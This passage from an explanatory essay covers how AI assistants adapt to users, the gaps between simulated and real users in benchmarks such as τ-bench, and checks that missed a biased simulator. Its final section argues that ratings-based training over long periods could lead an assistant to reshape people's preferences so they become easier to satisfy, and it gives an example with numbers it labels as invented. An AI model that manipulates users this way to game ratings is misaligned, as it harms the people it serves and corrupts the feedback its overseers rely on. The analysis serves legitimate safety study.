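*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, includes tests in which facts change partway through. Scores on this part ranged from 90.0% for the best model to 19.6% for the worst, the widest spread of its six parts. After a user had revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave one of the old prices. *Hy-MultiTurn* attributes this to the model's own earlier replies, which still contained the old values and competed with the new one. The TALENTS agent without its sharing step had a similar weakness when its partner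 was swapped. The mechanisms differ, but both systems need a way to give old evidence less weight.

An assistant can also remember the right fact and still fail to apply it properly. In another test, Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, remembered that the user had a cat and recognized that lilies are poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to them too. Goel and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in Overcooked, where an agent could correctly identify its partner's skill and still carry on with a job that didn't fit.

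### Whether simulated users predict real ones

Much of this evidence comes from simulated users, just as much of the Overcooked evidence comes from simulated cooks. Two studies have compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles customer-service requests, such as returning an order. The agent talks to a customer, normally played by another language model, and changes records in a database.

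Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the same customers in all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers gave all their details at once and stayed polite when things went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty following the role-playing instructions.

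A stronger model was not reliably a better stand-in for real customers. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about those customers. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests with simulated customers can come close to an agent's average success rate with people and still be far off for tasks of a given difficulty. The study used 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. This selection made the average success rate with simulated customers 50%, and the rate with people in the United States was 45.2%. But on the tasks where the agent had always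 failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

Part of the first gap is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of one in five on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks labelled impossible were solvable. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap, although that gap is based on only three tasks.

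The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of requests from white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Seshadri and colleagues found smaller, non-significant differences between countries. Changing only the model that played the customer raised the success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

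Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that was deliberately altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of three existing sets of checks detected it.

The 2019 imitators were clumsier than real cooks, while these simulated customers are more helpful than real ones. An agent trained with such customers would probably learn to rely on complete and patient instructions, much as the self-play agent learned to rely on a partner who used the top pot. Laban and colleagues argue that their simulated users were also easy to work with, so real losses on unfolding requests are probably larger. But real people might notice a wrong answer and say so, which would reduce the losses. Tests with simulated users alone can't show which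 effect is larger.

### What the games leave out

Players in Overcooked can't speak, so an agent in the ring layout has to guess which way its partner will go. An assistant can ask, and this is its biggest advantage over those agents. The robot studies suggest that words help, since everyone followed the robot that told them which way to turn the table. But people don't say everything they want, and they work out some of it only after seeing a first attempt. An assistant still has to infer a lot from what the person does, such as which suggestions they delete.

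The agent and the customer also don't always share a goal. In τ-bench, the agent has to follow the company's rules, so it is sometimes correct to refuse a customer's request. One person in the study by Zhou and colleagues demanded to know why the agent couldn't waive a fee. A customer who changes their behaviour in such a case may be trying to get round the rules, and an agent that always adapted would be easy to exploit.

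Finally, deployed assistants lack a reliable score. In Overcooked, the points measure how well a team did. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the right state, but people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successes, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Neither measure is clearly right. The automatic check can reject a solution that would have suited the customer, and some of the tasks are known to contain errors. Customers can't see the database, so they may leave happy even though the agent changed the wrong order.

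The methods from the games are hard to apply directly to deployed assistants. Layered training works because the agent receives a dependable reward when it and an adapting partner succeed together. An assistant rewarded by a person's rating may instead learn to do whatever raises the rating.

### Assistants that change what people want

Suppose a company trains an assistant to earn good ratings over months of use. Let $w_t$ be what the person wants in conversation $t$, and $a_t$ what the assistant does. If the person's wishes respond to the assistant, training maximises

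$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r(a_t,w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=f(w_t,a_t),$$

where $r$ is the rating and $f$ describes how the person changes. The assistant can raise the total by giving people what they want, or by changing $w_t$ into something that is easier to satisfy. It doesn't need any intention to manipulate, because training would favour the second method whenever it earned more. None of the studies above tested this with an assistant, so what follows is an argument with invented numbers.

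A person might like to compare several options before deciding. Suppose an assistant that lists options satisfies them in 80% of conversations, while one that names a single choice satisfies them in only 60% of the first ten. By then they have stopped comparing, and the second assistant satisfies them 95% of the time. Over ten conversations, listing options gets 8 good ratings on average and naming one choice gets 6. Over a hundred, the totals are 80 and 91.5. The second assistant has the higher total from the twenty-fourth conversation onward, so training that counts only short stretches of use would favour listing options, while training over longer stretches would favour the assistant that changes the person's habits.

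Whether the person is better off depends on whether we judge by their original or later preferences. The single choice succeeds by the later ones, but by the original ones it still satisfies them only 60% of the time, which is worse than the list. We can't use the later ratings to choose between these standards, because those ratings already reflect the changed preferences.

The opposing view is that much influence is ordinary help. People ask for advice because they want to be able to change their minds, and a good teacher changes what a student enjoys reading. The person in the example may be glad to spend less time comparing. No assistant can avoid influencing people, since even one that always lists five options teaches them to expect five. The image experiment shows a harmless case, in which the model changed how people wrote and they came closer to the picture they were trying to copy.

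However, that experiment had a fixed target, so the researchers could check that the change served it. This is why changes in method are easier to defend than changes in aim. If an assistant teaches someone a faster way to plan meals, they can compare the result with what they wanted before. But if it makes them stop caring about variety, that comparison is no longer enough to judge whether the change was good.

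Training only on the current conversation would remove the reward for changing people over time, but it would also remove the reward for help whose benefits come later, such as explaining a method instead of supplying the answer. A company could instead keep rewarding long-term results but limit how the assistant influences people, for instance by requiring it to give reasons they can check and to leave their other options available. The company could also ask people what kinds of influence they accept. Unlike the cooking agents, a chat assistant can ask this in words, although people may find it hard to agree in advance to a change they don't foresee.
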